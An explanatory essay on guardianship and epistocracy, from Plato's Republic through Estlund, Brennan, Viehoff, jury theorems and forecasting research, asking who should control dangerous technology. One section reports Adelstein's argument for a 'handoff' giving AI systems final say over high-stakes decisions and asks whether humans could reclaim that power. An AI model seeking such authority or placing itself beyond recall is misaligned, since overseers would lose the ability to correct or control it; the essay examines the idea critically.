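# Rule by a trusted few over powerful technology, and how to tell who can be trusted

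## What rule by a small informed group means

When a few people are the first to learn how to build a technology that could harm everyone, somebody has to decide whether they go ahead, and it is far from obvious who. Suppose forty people in a laboratory have worked out how to make a common virus much deadlier, using a method that would also help vaccine designers. Suppose too that they understand the risk better than any parliament does and wish nobody harm. They can take the decision to an elected government, which will be slow and may well get the science wrong. Or they can decide among themselves whether to go on and whom to tell, because they know more and mean well.

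Deciding among themselves would be a small case of guardianship, which is rule by a small group, the guardians, who hold power because of their superior knowledge and virtue and do not answer in the ordinary way to the people they rule. The American political scientist Robert Dahl took the term from Plato in *Democracy and its critics* (1989), where he devoted one chapter to the idea and the next to criticizing it. Guardianship is a form of epistocracy, which is any arrangement that distributes political power by knowledge or competence. It is the most concentrated form because only the guardians have votes. A law that gave university graduates a second vote would also be epistocratic, but everyone else would still have one.

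Dahl, in *On Democracy* (1998), lets an imaginary guardian make the case, and the speech opens with a concession. The guardian agrees that everybody's good counts equally and promises to weigh it equally, and denies only that ordinary people know how to bring that good about. So it is no answer to a would-be guardian to insist that all people are of equal worth. According to Dahl the advocate has to establish two separate things: that some group really does know better which ends a government should seek and how to reach them, and that its members are so devoted to the public good that everyone else can safely leave them in charge. (Dahl doubted the first and thought that history told heavily against the second.)

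### Guardianship and its neighbours

Expert advice is the easiest thing to distinguish from guardianship, because the person advised still decides. Dahl quotes an old adage that experts should be "on tap, not on top". A patient, for example, can refuse treatment even from a physician who is always right.

Some people use "technocracy" for any kind of rule by experts. In its narrower sense, experts choose the means and somebody else chooses the ends. For example, a parliament asks for stable prices, and economists pick the interest rate that will deliver them. Guardians choose the ends as well. The distinction isn't sharp, because choosing the means often involves settling a trade-off, such as how much unemployment to accept for a point less of inflation, and an expert who settles enough of those has started to govern.

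Like guardians, elected representatives are a few people who decide for millions, but voters choose representatives and can remove them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines democracy as collective decision making with a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage. In a representative system that stage is the election, which guardianship lacks.

An ordinary dictator does not answer to the ruled either, but may claim the right to rule by birth or conquest, or make no claim at all. Guardians claim that right on the grounds that they know better and mean well. Their rule is very different from a dictator's if this is true, but if it is false, they are dictators with a more appealing justification. People on the outside could go for years without being able to tell which kind of rule they live under.

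### Plato's proposal

Plato made the original proposal in *The Republic*, a dialogue of about 375 BC in which his teacher Socrates designs an ideal city ruled by philosophers. A listener, Adeimantus, objects that most lifelong students of philosophy become rogues and that the best of them are useless. Socrates agrees, and explains their uselessness by comparing the city to a ship. The captain is bigger and stronger than anyone in the crew, but he is rather deaf and short-sighted and knows little about navigation. The sailors quarrel over the helm, though none of them has learned to steer and they insist that nobody can teach it. They drug the captain, seize the ship and take its stores, and they call the one man who studies the stars and winds a good-for-nothing. On the usual reading, the captain stands for the people, the sailors for the politicians who court them, and the star-gazer for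 the philosopher. Socrates adds that a pilot should not have to beg for the helm, just as a physician should not have to go looking for patients.

Plato's comparison of the state to a ship is partly convincing. Steering is a skill, and popularity with the crew is poor evidence of it. But a pilot takes passengers to a port they have chosen, so the pilot is at most a technocrat. Plato's philosophers also choose the destination, because Plato believed that a few people could come to know the good itself after long study. The comparison won't persuade a reader who doubts that such knowledge exists.

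In Plato's *Republic* (Paul Shorey's translation, 1930), future rulers are tested and trained from childhood until the age of fifty. As children they are given tasks in which it is easy to forget the city's interest or be argued out of it. They then face hardships, frights and pleasures, which Plato likens to testing gold in the fire. The best enter a select class at twenty and spend ten years connecting the sciences they learned piecemeal as children. At thirty, the best of that class begin five years of dialectic, which is reasoned argument about first principles. Socrates delays it until then because the young treat argument as a game. They next spend fifteen years in military and other offices, to see whether they stand firm under temptation. Those who come through all this, women as well as men, rule from the age of fifty. They take turns, regard ruling as a duty, and train their own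 successors.

Plato did not think education alone was enough to make the guardians trustworthy. When his companion Glaucon says their education was surely good, Socrates declines to affirm it and describes how they must live. They may own nothing beyond necessities. They eat at a common table, receive just enough food from the other citizens to last the year, and may not touch gold or silver or stay under the same roof with it. Plato compares the guardians to watchdogs that might turn on the flock. He warns that if they acquire their own land and money, they will become the enemies and masters of the people they were supposed to protect.

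The ban on private families, which comes later in *The Republic*, serves the same purpose. Partners and children belong to the whole class, and no parent knows which child is whose, so guardians have no household to enrich and no reason to quarrel over what is "mine" and "not mine". Aristotle objected that such a city would split into two hostile camps. Shorey replies in a note that Plato had pointed out this danger first and designed his precautions against it. The reply is fair to Plato, but it doesn't settle whether the precautions would work.

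The city's founders are to persuade the rest of the citizens that a god mixed gold into the rulers, silver into their helpers, and iron and brass into the farmers and craftsmen. Socrates openly calls this story a falsehood and hopes that even the rulers will come to believe it. Plato thought hard about how the people choosing rulers could recognise a good one, but he gave the farmers no way to check the result.

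### Four questions about a grant of power

Any grant of power can be described by what it covers, how long it lasts, who can take it back, and who can see what the holder does with it. Power is revocable when those who granted it can take it back in practice. A parliament may have the legal right to dismiss a general, but the general's power is revocable only if the troops would accept the dismissal.

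A surgeon has power over one patient's body for the length of one operation, while nurses and an anaesthetist watch. The patient can refuse until the anaesthetic takes effect, and then can't withdraw consent for some hours. The patient decides whether to have the operation, as Dahl observes of medical treatment in general.

A central bank typically sets a country's base interest rate, and its governors serve fixed terms. Elected politicians usually cannot overrule a particular decision, but they can change the law that sets the bank's task, so the delegation is limited. Anyone can read the decision on the day the bank announces it and later compare it with how prices changed.

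Plato's rulers have power over everything, including who has children with whom, and they keep it for life. Plato gives no one else a way to remove them. Anyone may enter the rulers' houses, but the rulers secretly rig the lottery that pairs couples, so that the losers will blame their luck. Socrates expects rulers to need "a considerable dose of falsehood and deceit" for their subjects' good.

The surgeon, the central banker and the philosopher all know far more than the people under their power, and the gap is probably as wide in surgery as anywhere. The gap in knowledge therefore can't explain why the surgeon's power is easy to accept and the philosopher's is hard to accept. The surgeon's power is narrow and brief, others are there to witness its use, and the patient chose to grant it. Advocates of guardianship have compared rulers to doctors since Plato, but the comparison leaves out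 these differences. It also leaves out force, since a government, unlike a doctor, can imprison people for ignoring its advice.

### Authority, competence and good motivation

Talk about trusted rulers slides easily between being in charge, being right and being good. These can come apart in a single person.

Authority is a right to decide for others that gives them a duty to comply. It differs from the power to force them. A hijacker can make passengers obey, but they do no wrong if they slip away. Authority also differs from being right, as the captain in Plato's story of the ship shows. He has authority because the ship is in his charge, even though he can barely navigate.

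Competence means reliably making correct decisions in a stated field. A skilled forger judges very reliably which paper and ink will pass, but has no right to issue banknotes and no goodwill towards the shopkeepers who accept them. Plato feared ability without goodwill more than stupidity. In *The Republic*, Socrates argues that great crimes come from gifted natures ruined by a bad education, and that weak natures are hardly capable of them.

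Good motivation is a settled disposition to use power for the benefit of the people it affects, even when nobody can check or punish its use. It doesn't guarantee competence or legitimate authority. A passer-by who drags an injured driver out of a car and damages the driver's spine may have the best motives but no medical competence and no authority over anyone. Plato also describes this failing in *The Republic*, where he calls a soul lame if it hates deliberate lies but is comfortable in its own ignorance.

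Trustworthiness means having both the competence and the motivation to use a specific power well for a specific period. Both limits matter. A surgeon whom a patient rightly trusts to remove a gall bladder may be hopeless with a national budget, and someone who would use an office well for a year among watchful colleagues might not do so for thirty years alone. Trustworthiness also does not confer authority. Plato's star-gazer knows how to steer the ship, but even if he wants everyone to arrive safely, it does not follow that the crew has a duty to obey him. The philosopher David Estlund has proposed a further condition, an acceptability requirement, under which power over people must have a justification that is acceptable from every qualified point of view.

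Good motivation is harder to observe than competence, because the definition covers how people act when nobody is looking. A badly motivated candidate who wants to gain or keep power has every reason to imitate a well-motivated one for as long as that takes. Plato knew about sham philosophers, and his trials are severe enough to expose many of them, but every trial comes before the candidate has supreme power. Decades of good conduct show how people act while somebody else controls their promotion, but the citizens would be relying on how they act afterwards.

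### Developers or AI systems as guardians

The proposal now has two versions that concern artificial intelligence (AI). In the first, the guardians are developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Their staff understand the systems better than legislators do, and because of that knowledge and their good intentions, they would decide for everyone what to build and what risks to run. In the second, the guardians are the AI systems themselves. Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, argues for this version in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), written under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog. He proposes a "handoff", which means giving AI systems the final say on high-stakes decisions. He expects that they could come to exceed people in virtue and intelligence, Plato's two qualifications, and also in speed. He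 would hand over most decisions only after strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, and after they had done well with lesser responsibilities such as running a company, much as Plato's candidates spend fifteen years in minor office. Adelstein compares the handoff to representative democracy, in which voters already pass power to a few people they elect. But voters get their power back at the next election. Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discussed separately, for Forethought, whether people should be able to take power back from AI systems. If people could not, the systems would be guardians in Plato's sense.

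## From knowing better to having the right to rule

Developers and AI systems would start with the same claim as Plato's philosophers, that they know better than the people they would rule. Even if they do, that alone doesn't explain why other people would have a duty to obey them. Some of the best-known critics of guardianship accept that the guardians know better and object only to the inference that others must therefore obey.

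### The argument in premises

Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), found three tenets beneath most defences of epistocracy. Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, restates them. With a conclusion added, they are roughly these:

1. Truth: at least some political questions have correct answers.
2. Knowledge: some people know more of those answers than others do.
3. Authority: when some people know more, this justifies giving them political authority over people who know less.
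4. Therefore the people who know more should have political authority over the rest.

The truth tenet is weaker than it sounds, and people can accept it without believing in Plato's knowledge of the good itself. As Estlund (2009) points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, anyone who thinks that gender discrimination is unjust already accepts one truth about politics. The knowledge tenet is nearly as hard to deny, since voters who reject a candidate as a fool are relying on it. But it only compares individuals. The case for guardianship also requires that the wisest few decide better as a group than a larger body that includes them, which is partly an empirical claim.

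Estlund assumes for the sake of argument that the people who know best would also do what they know to be right. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, makes the same assumption, though he expects many readers to think that the corrupting effect of power is the strongest objection. So both philosophers' objections, if they succeed, apply even to guardians of perfect character.

### What a dangerous technology adds

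Plato applied his argument to every political decision. A technology that could ruin a society supports a narrower version, limited to decisions about that technology, with three extra premises:

5. Some errors with the technology are irreversible.
6. Some of the facts must stay secret, because publishing them would tell people how to do the harm.
7. Some of the decisions come too fast, or are too complex, for the public to make.

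These premises matter because democracies normally survive their mistakes. Voters can repeal a bad law but can't undo the release of a virus. Open debate often exposes experts who are wrong, which it can't do if only the experts may see the evidence. A parliament that would take a year to find the right answer can't help if the decision must be made tonight.

Jeffrey's *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion* defends something close to the premise about speed and complexity. She argues that specialised institutions hold knowledge about epidemics or climate change that ordinary citizens couldn't work out together even with the research in front of them, and that these institutions have practised procedures for deciding quickly. One example is FEMA, the American disaster agency, whose powers begin only when a president or state governor declares an emergency. After Hurricane Katrina, people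 blamed Louisiana's governor and the mayor of New Orleans for declaring one too slowly. Jeffrey imagines merging the agency with the National Weather Service, so that a finding by the forecasters would start its powers automatically, without the agreement of any elected official.

The best-known case for exceptional control is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom calls a world vulnerable if there is some level of technology at which civilization almost certainly suffers devastation by default. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a forum post about the article, gives his threshold for devastation as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. "By default" refers to what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, in which states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing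 things that almost everybody condemns, no body can govern the whole world, and people have very different motives.

Bostrom imagines a world in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. Among billions of people with every kind of motive, somebody would use one. Punishing the culprit afterwards wouldn't protect anybody, so the state would have to prevent every attempt. He concludes that stabilising a vulnerable world would take far greater powers of preventive policing and global governance than exist now.

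He presents this as a hypothesis, and his examples are either counterfactual history or speculation about the future. He also offers it as a perspective from which to weigh the risks and benefits of ubiquitous surveillance or a world with a single dominant power, without recommending either. Even someone who accepts the whole hypothesis has a case only for strong control, which an elected government could in principle exercise under a law that legislators had debated in public. A would-be guardian still has to show that the few people who understand the technology should be in charge, and that requires the authority tenet.

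### Obeying as a service to oneself

The most promising defence of that tenet is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's service conception of authority, which holds that the point of authority is to serve the person who obeys. On this view, one person has authority over another if the second will act better on the reasons that already apply to him by obeying than by judging for himself.

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, illustrates his own variant of Raz's idea with a heart attack on a plane. A doctor on board can't resuscitate the patient herself but can tell another passenger how to do it. That passenger already has a duty to try to save the patient, and the best way to do so is to follow the doctor's orders. He therefore ought to do what the doctor says because the doctor says it. The order replaces his own opinion about what to do next. If he weighed each instruction against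 his own hunches, he would lose the benefit of having a doctor there.

On this account, an expert's power depends entirely on the good it does the person who obeys, and is not a reward for being clever. Viehoff sees no reason why respecting experts should mean obeying them, since people could instead listen to them carefully or give them trophies.

The doctor's authority is also conditional, because the order wouldn't give the passenger a reason to save the patient if he didn't already have one. Governments claim authority without this condition when they require parents to send their children to school, whatever the parents' aims. To govern on Raz's basis, guardians would therefore have to judge reliably which ends matter and how to balance them, as well as how to reach them. Forty virologists may know exactly how a modified virus spreads, but a career in virology doesn't obviously train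 them to judge whether a faster vaccine is worth a one-in-a-thousand chance of an outbreak.

### Estlund's acceptability requirement

Estlund calls the step from being right to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" Brennan, who disagrees with him about much else, gives the example of a nutritionist who knows which diet would do somebody good and still may not impose it. A surgeon has the patient's consent, but most people have never consented to their government. (Lippert-Rasmussen isn't sure that this is a fallacy at all. He thinks it may just be a false view about what gives people authority.)

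Raz's answer to Estlund's question is that the guardian is boss because other people will do better by obeying. Under Estlund's acceptability requirement, that answer could be true and still not be good enough, because people with qualified points of view could reject it. Not every point of view qualifies, so a man who believes that his race should rule the others cannot veto equal rights. But a point of view can be mistaken and still qualify. Even if the pope has a pipeline to God's will, Estlund says, it doesn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

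The philosopher David Enoch objected that Estlund hardly argues for this requirement and chooses the qualified views ad hoc. In *Reply to Commentators*, Estlund (2009) concedes that his positive argument is slight, mainly extending the idea of toleration, and that he has no general account of which views qualify. He considers these limitations but not serious defects. They look more serious in a dispute about catastrophic technology, because a would-be guardian will say that anyone who would rather risk the catastrophe than obey is unreasonable, and Estlund has no general rule for deciding whether that is true.

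Estlund's case against guardians is then that qualified people can doubt anyone's superior political judgement, even when it is real, so it cannot justify power over them. The hardest test for this claim is the proposal by John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, to give educated citizens extra votes. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), Estlund accepts that a better educated population will tend to rule more wisely, and that nobody can reasonably deny this. But he denies that a partly educated society would therefore do better to give its educated members more votes, because they may share some other trait that damages their judgement. For example, if the people who sought an education were more racist than others and stayed that way afterwards, their racism might cancel out the benefit of what they had learned.

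A government could try to correct for the biases it knows about, but Estlund thinks an objector doesn't have to name one. His example is the literacy tests that states in the American South once used to keep Black citizens from voting. Even if such a test had no measurable racial effect, he says, it would be reasonable to worry that literacy goes along with some other bias that nobody has detected. He admits that he has no further argument for this. This matters because it is easy to raise an unspecified worry about any group, and the philosopher Yuval Eylon raised it about majorities. Estlund replied that majority rule, unlike a scheme of extra votes, doesn't single anyone out as wiser, and that his theory assumes voters who care about the common good.

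Virologists are open to the same kind of doubt. They have similar training, and their careers may depend on the research going ahead. A farmer who believes everything they say about viruses could still suspect that people who choose such work are unusually relaxed about its dangers.

Estlund still thinks knowledge is relevant to authority. If fairness were all that mattered, a society could toss coins instead of holding elections. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must not release a convicted prisoner whom he privately thinks innocent, partly because trials tend, however imperfectly, to convict the guilty. Democratic decisions similarly bind people because the procedure does better than chance, and better than any rival that all qualified points of view could accept. Estlund allows that some group of experts might be more accurate still. Giving up that extra accuracy is a modest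 loss when the likely error is a wasteful tax, but a much greater one when the error is irreversible.

### A right to competent rulers

Brennan thinks that people are entitled to more than a procedure that beats chance. He imagines three juries. One ignores the trial, one convicts because of bizarre conspiracy theories, and one convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. No defendant would have a duty to accept those verdicts, even if one happened to be correct. Brennan concludes that it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, through decisions that are incompetent or made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people. He calls this the competence principle, and he applies it to voters too because they impose rulers on everyone, including children and people who voted the other way.

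This lets him replace the authority tenet with an "anti-authority tenet", on which ignorance or unreasonableness about politics justifies withholding power from someone. He then has to show only that incompetent people shouldn't be bosses, not that experts should be. In practice he has in mind a voter exam on basic social science and the candidates.

Brennan accepts the acceptability requirement and grants, for the sake of argument, that any such exam would violate it. But he points out that voting ages violate it too. Reasonable people disagree about where to draw the line, and some seventeen-year-olds would vote better than many adults. He thinks this is a real but small injustice, and that enforcing the verdicts of juries known to be incompetent is far worse. If an exam is about as unjust as a voting age, and universal suffrage is about as unjust as those juries, the exam is the lesser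 evil. He concedes that a ruling party might rig the exam, and suggests trying it first in one American state.

This argument gives a would-be guardian limited support. Brennan's exam would leave power with everyone who passed, which could be millions of people. His principle also binds guardians strictly. A good record doesn't excuse one careless verdict, because the defendant in that case can answer that his life is at stake. And in all of Brennan's examples, the jurors admit how they reached their verdict or other strong evidence reveals it, whereas guardians who work in secret wouldn't have to admit anything.

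Lippert-Rasmussen instead objects that Estlund pictures epistocracy as a tiny elite ruling everyone else autocratically, which leaves out milder kinds. For example, judges' votes could count for more in a referendum on criminal justice, and teachers' votes for more in one on schools, so anyone might have extra weight on some question. Most people already believe adults should have political authority over children, who know less. He argues that the acceptability requirement does not rule out plural voting or unequal political authority in general.

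He nevertheless agrees with Estlund that expertise doesn't automatically confer authority, because the available options can depend on who is choosing. In an epidemic, a secretive committee might pick the best plan that works without public cooperation, while an elected government that people trust could choose among plans that rely on volunteers. Even the third-best of those plans might save more lives than the committee's. This doesn't settle who should rule in any particular case, though. With a dangerous technology, the committee could have the advantage, since a public debate might reveal the information that the safest plan keeps hidden.

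### Choosing whom to obey

Viehoff bases an objection to epistocracy on the service conception itself, without relying on doubts about expertise or on the acceptability requirement. On that conception, expert authority can be justified only as a remedy for the unreliability of the person who obeys. But that person first has to work out whom to obey. If he is just as unreliable about that, obeying doesn't remedy anything, and the expert has no authority over him.

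Suppose, for illustration, that a citizen who judges for herself is right 60 per cent of the time, a genuine expert 90 per cent and an impostor 30 per cent. If she picks the genuine expert half the time, obeying makes her right (0.5 × 90) + (0.5 × 30) = 60 per cent of the time, which is no better than judging for herself. If impostors are right only 10 per cent of the time, she has to pick the genuine expert more than 62.5 per cent of the time to do better by obeying. She needs to be better at spotting impostors when their judgment is worse, and their errors could be very bad if the technology is irreversible.

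Viehoff calls this the identifiability condition. It concerns what people can find out, so someone who could easily recognise the expert but doesn't bother still has a duty to obey. Political authority must also meet a convergence condition. A government's decisions about property or defence only work if most people comply, so most people must have reason to obey the same expert.

He doubts that both conditions can hold at once in a society whose members disagree about morality. People who can't make shoes can still tell who makes good ones by trying them on. But people can check a record of moral judgements only against their own considered moral views, which differ, so they will pick different experts. They might more easily agree on general qualities to look for, such as freedom from bias, but many people have those qualities, so they don't single out one ruler for everybody.

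Viehoff notes an exception in a footnote. Someone may find that whenever she and a friend disagree in a hurry, she agrees with the friend once she has had time to think. She then has good evidence that the friend judges better under pressure. Guardians of a fast-moving technology would need this sort of evidence, but secrecy would make it hard to get because the public couldn't review their decisions afterward.

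Citizens might instead follow a simple rule without knowing why it works, as small children obey their parents. If a society obeyed everyone with a certain title, and the titleholders happened to be wise, people would benefit without having to judge anyone's wisdom. Viehoff objects that power brings admiration and money, so people without the wisdom would seek the title too. Citizens who never knew the title was supposed to indicate wisdom couldn't tell when it stopped doing so. The titleholders would have little reason to tell them, and in politics there is usually nobody else in a position to step in.

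On Viehoff's account, therefore, verification must come before guardians can claim a right to rule. If the public cannot distinguish genuine guardians from imitators, the genuine ones get no authority from their expertise, however wise and kind they are. The special premises about technology make this requirement harder to meet. Secret decisions leave no public record to examine, and where errors are irreversible, the first clear evidence against a guardian may come too late to help.

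A defender of guardianship could reply by limiting the guardians' task to preventing a catastrophe. People who disagree about justice almost all want to avoid one, so the public would have to recognise technical skill instead of moral wisdom. Viehoff leaves some room for this. He says that if citizens have a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of a disease, a government's chief scientist may have authority over how they do it. Jeffrey argues that non-experts mostly agree about who the scientific experts are, because they trust the credentials that scientific communities award. But the reply works only until preventing a catastrophe means deciding how much surveillance to accept or which medical research to give up, because people disagree morally about those choices.

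Viehoff also separates the duty to obey experts from the practice of appointing them. Suppose an office has authority for a reason other than expertise, such as the need to coordinate people. Then everyone is better off if a more reliable person holds it, even if most of them could never tell that she was more reliable. Only those who make the appointment have to judge that. An elected government could appoint a virologist to license dangerous experiments on this basis. Her authority would come from the office, and the government would have to verify her reliability.

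### Competence through elections

Landa and Pevnick argue in *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy* that we don't have to choose between democracy and epistocracy. Elected representatives rule everyone else, and in a well-designed system they should be more competent than ordinary citizens voting directly on laws.

The first is the incentives that holding office creates. A legislator's vote among a few hundred is far more likely to be decisive than a citizen's vote among millions, so she has more reason to study the question. She could also lose her seat if the results are bad. Landa and Pevnick argue that both incentives would work on any reasonably able person, even if all citizens were equally competent before taking office. Their argument therefore doesn't require people to agree in advance on who is wiser, or depend on a specially chosen group whose hidden biases might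 spoil its judgement.

The second is that voters can choose able candidates and replace those who turn out badly. People will disagree about who is able, but the losers can try again at the next election, and anyone may stand. If the winners share a harmful bias, voters should notice worse results and try somebody else. Landa and Pevnick think the real grievance against epistocracy is being permanently subject to people whose competence one doesn't accept. Estlund disagrees because he thinks unequal voting power needs a special justification even when it is temporary. But an election gives no citizen more votes than another, so his objection is weaker against representatives than against Mill's graduates.

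Landa and Pevnick call their models aspirational and say many existing democracies fall well short of them. The models depend on voters being able to judge results, which is much easier than judging policies. Voters need little expertise to know that there have been no major terrorist attacks, but a great deal to know how to prevent them with the least harm to civil liberties. When a technology is dangerous, even the results are hard to judge. If the government bans a line of research and no disaster follows, voters can't tell whether the ban prevented one or was unnecessary. Landa and Pevnick note that officials often behave well even when voters pay little attention, because voters could start looking into officials' conduct at any time. That threat is much weaker when the facts are secret.

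## Whether a small informed group decides better

Forty virologists know more about viruses than forty people picked at random, but the case for guardianship also requires that they decide better alone than as part of a larger group. This is open to doubt even if they mean well, because a few very able people can all make the same mistake, and a large group can be reliable even when its individual members are not.

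### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest mathematical reason for trusting large groups is a theorem published in 1785 by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. It covers a vote between two options, one of which is correct whatever the voters think. It assumes that every voter has the same chance, above 50 per cent, of picking the correct option, and that the votes are statistically independent, so one voter being right doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 100 per cent.

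Take five experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time. There are ten ways to choose three of them, so the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or 20.48 per cent. The chance of exactly four is 40.96 per cent, and of all five 32.77 per cent. Adding these up, the majority is right 94.2 per cent of the time. The same calculation for larger and less able groups gives:

| Voters | Each voter is right | The majority is right |
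|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 94.2% |
| 101 | 55% | 84% |
| 1,001 | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | 45% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 45% | under 0.1% |

The five experts are right more often than a majority of 101 people who are each only slightly better than a coin flip, but less often than a majority of 1,001 of them. The two groups do equally well when the crowd has about 250 people. The last two rows show the same theorem in reverse, where people are wrong more often than right and adding more of them makes the majority worse. That could easily happen with a technical question whose obvious answer is false. If the facts are secret and the public can only guess, each voter is right half the time and so is the majority, however large it is.

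Real votes are rarely independent. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that their votes still have common causes, such as shared evidence and shared ways of thinking. Suppose the evidence is sound nine times out of ten, and each voter is then right 60 per cent of the time. When the evidence is misleading, each voter has only a 10 per cent chance of being right. Each is still right 55 per cent of the time overall, but a majority of 1,001 is now right only 90 per cent of the time. Adding a million voters wouldn't help, because they would all have the same misleading evidence.

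Small groups of experts have this problem too, perhaps more severely, because they often trained in the same places and read the same journals. If the five experts adopt the view of one senior colleague on half of all questions and judge independently on the rest, and she is also right 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right (0.5 × 80) + (0.5 × 94.2) = 87.1 per cent of the time. If they always defer to her, their majority is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single expert.

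The theorem also assumes that everybody is equally competent, which a would-be guardian denies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes unequal competence as the main threat to the claim that larger groups are more reliable. If two people who are right 55 per cent of the time join the five experts, and all seven votes count equally, the majority's accuracy falls from 94.2 to 91.6 per cent. But if a thousand such people join, it rises above 99.9 per cent, provided their errors are independent. So a reason to keep a committee small is not necessarily a reason against consulting the whole country. Anyone who wants to exclude the less competent voters also has to identify them, which outsiders may find hard.

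### Diverse problem-solvers

A group that talks can find answers that none of its members had at the start, whereas voting only adds up opinions people already hold. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page reported that a team chosen at random from a varied pool of able problem-solvers did better than a team of the best individual performers.

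The problem-solvers in the experiment were simple computer programs. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reran it with 2,000 points arranged in a loop. Each point had a random height from 1 to 100, representing the quality of an answer. A solver was a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 12, such as 4, 12 and 5. This solver checked the point four steps ahead and moved there if it was higher, then tried twelve steps, then five, and repeated the list until no step led higher. In a group, each solver started where the previous one got stuck, and the search ended when all of them were stuck. Groups of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for groups of the nine best individual solvers. The random group did better on 97.6 per cent of the 1,000 loops tested.

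The best solvers lost because they were too similar. On one landscape, all nine had the step lengths 4 and 12 in their lists, so they tended to get stuck in the same places. Nine random solvers had more step lengths between them, so one could often carry on where another had stopped.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore built a defence of democracy on this result in *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (2012). She divides democratic decisions into deliberation, where people look for solutions, and voting, where they predict which solution will work best. She argues that having people who think in different ways matters more than individual ability in deliberation, and as much as ability in voting. The easiest way to get that variety is to include more people, even if this lowers the average ability. Since millions of people can't hold one discussion, she would choose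 representatives by lottery, because elections are likely to produce a less varied group.

Landemore thinks that on most political questions the group as a whole knows best, so no smaller set of knowers has a claim to rule. She therefore doesn't need Estlund's distinction between being right and having the authority to rule. She accepts that a majority will magnify any prejudice that most voters share, but thinks that a free society with minimally informed voters is unlikely to lack both accuracy and variety.

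Her argument relies on a theorem that Hong and Page presented alongside their simulation. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is trivial. Thompson illustrates this with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws pick a mixed group of fifty solvers, almost certainly including at least one copy of each of the six. Ten thousand throws produce far more than fifty copies of the single best solver, so the best fifty are all identical. The mixed group wins because the theorem's assumptions guarantee that all six solvers together always find the right answer and that the best one alone sometimes fails. But an employer can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, and ten human painters, unlike ten copies of a program, wouldn't all paint the same wall.

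Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as Hong and Page first stated it, though it no longer works if no two answers are equally good. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, adds that the assumptions imply that the random group always ends up unanimous and correct, which is a poor description of politics. The assumptions also require everyone to rank the possible answers the same way. Citizens who disagree about whether safety is worth more than a faster vaccine don't do that, so one may see a change as an improvement while another sees it as a step backwards.

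*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (Weymark 2015) proved that the theorem can't apply to a yes-or-no decision. Hong and Page assume that no solver ever makes an answer worse, that no solver always finds the best answer, and that for every answer except the best, at least one solver can improve on it. If there are only two answers, a solver who improves on the wrong one must move to the right one. The same solver will also stay at the right one when starting there, because no solver makes an answer worse. That solver always finds the best answer, which contradicts the second assumption. Whether to go ahead with a dangerous experiment is a decision of this kind, at least until somebody suggests a third option, such as a safer version.

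Thompson's criticism of the simulation was weaker. She argued that the random team won because it was random, and showed that teams with the highest "diversity" on Hong and Page's measure did worse than typical random ones. Grim and colleagues found that this result depends on how diversity is measured. Teams chosen so that their lists covered as many different step lengths as possible beat the random ones by a significant margin.

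Grim and colleagues objected to using the result against experts for a different reason. A solver's success on one random landscape doesn't predict how it will do on the next, so the "best" solvers are just the luckiest. An expert on fuel economy, by contrast, should be able to judge next year's cars as well as this year's. They therefore made the landscapes smoother, so that neighbouring points had similar heights, and found that skill began to carry over from one landscape to another. Once the landscapes were smooth enough, teams of the best performers slightly outperformed random teams (0.760 to 0.756 in one comparison). Random teams regained the lead when the solvers had a wider range of step lengths to draw on. They also did better when everyone searched at once and the group adopted the best result. In many respects, mixed teams of top performers and random solvers did better than either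 kind alone.

These models show that a team of the best individuals isn't always the best team, but they can't show whether forty virologists should bring in outsiders. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, also reran Hong and Page's models and concluded that they give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) reports that earlier studies of actual groups found diversity matters more when people estimate a quantity, and ability matters more when they solve hard technical or mathematical problems. A would-be guardian can fairly cite the finding about ability when the task is designing a safe virus, but the finding about diversity is more relevant to estimating how many people an escaped virus would kill.

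### How well experts forecast

Decisions about a dangerous technology depend on forecasts, and experts in politics have a poor record of forecasting. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock reported the best-known study in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Starting in the 1980s, he recruited 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. He typically gave them three possible futures, in which something stayed the same, increased or decreased, and asked how likely each was. By 2003 he had collected about 82,000 forecasts, which he checked against what had happened.

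The experts did about as well as someone who gives all three outcomes equal probability, and simple statistical rules that extended past trends did better. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-read people forecasting outside their own field. Undergraduates who had read only a short briefing did worse than both groups, so some knowledge clearly helped. Tetlock also found that forecasters who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. This is a reason for caution about giving power to people with a confident vision of the future.

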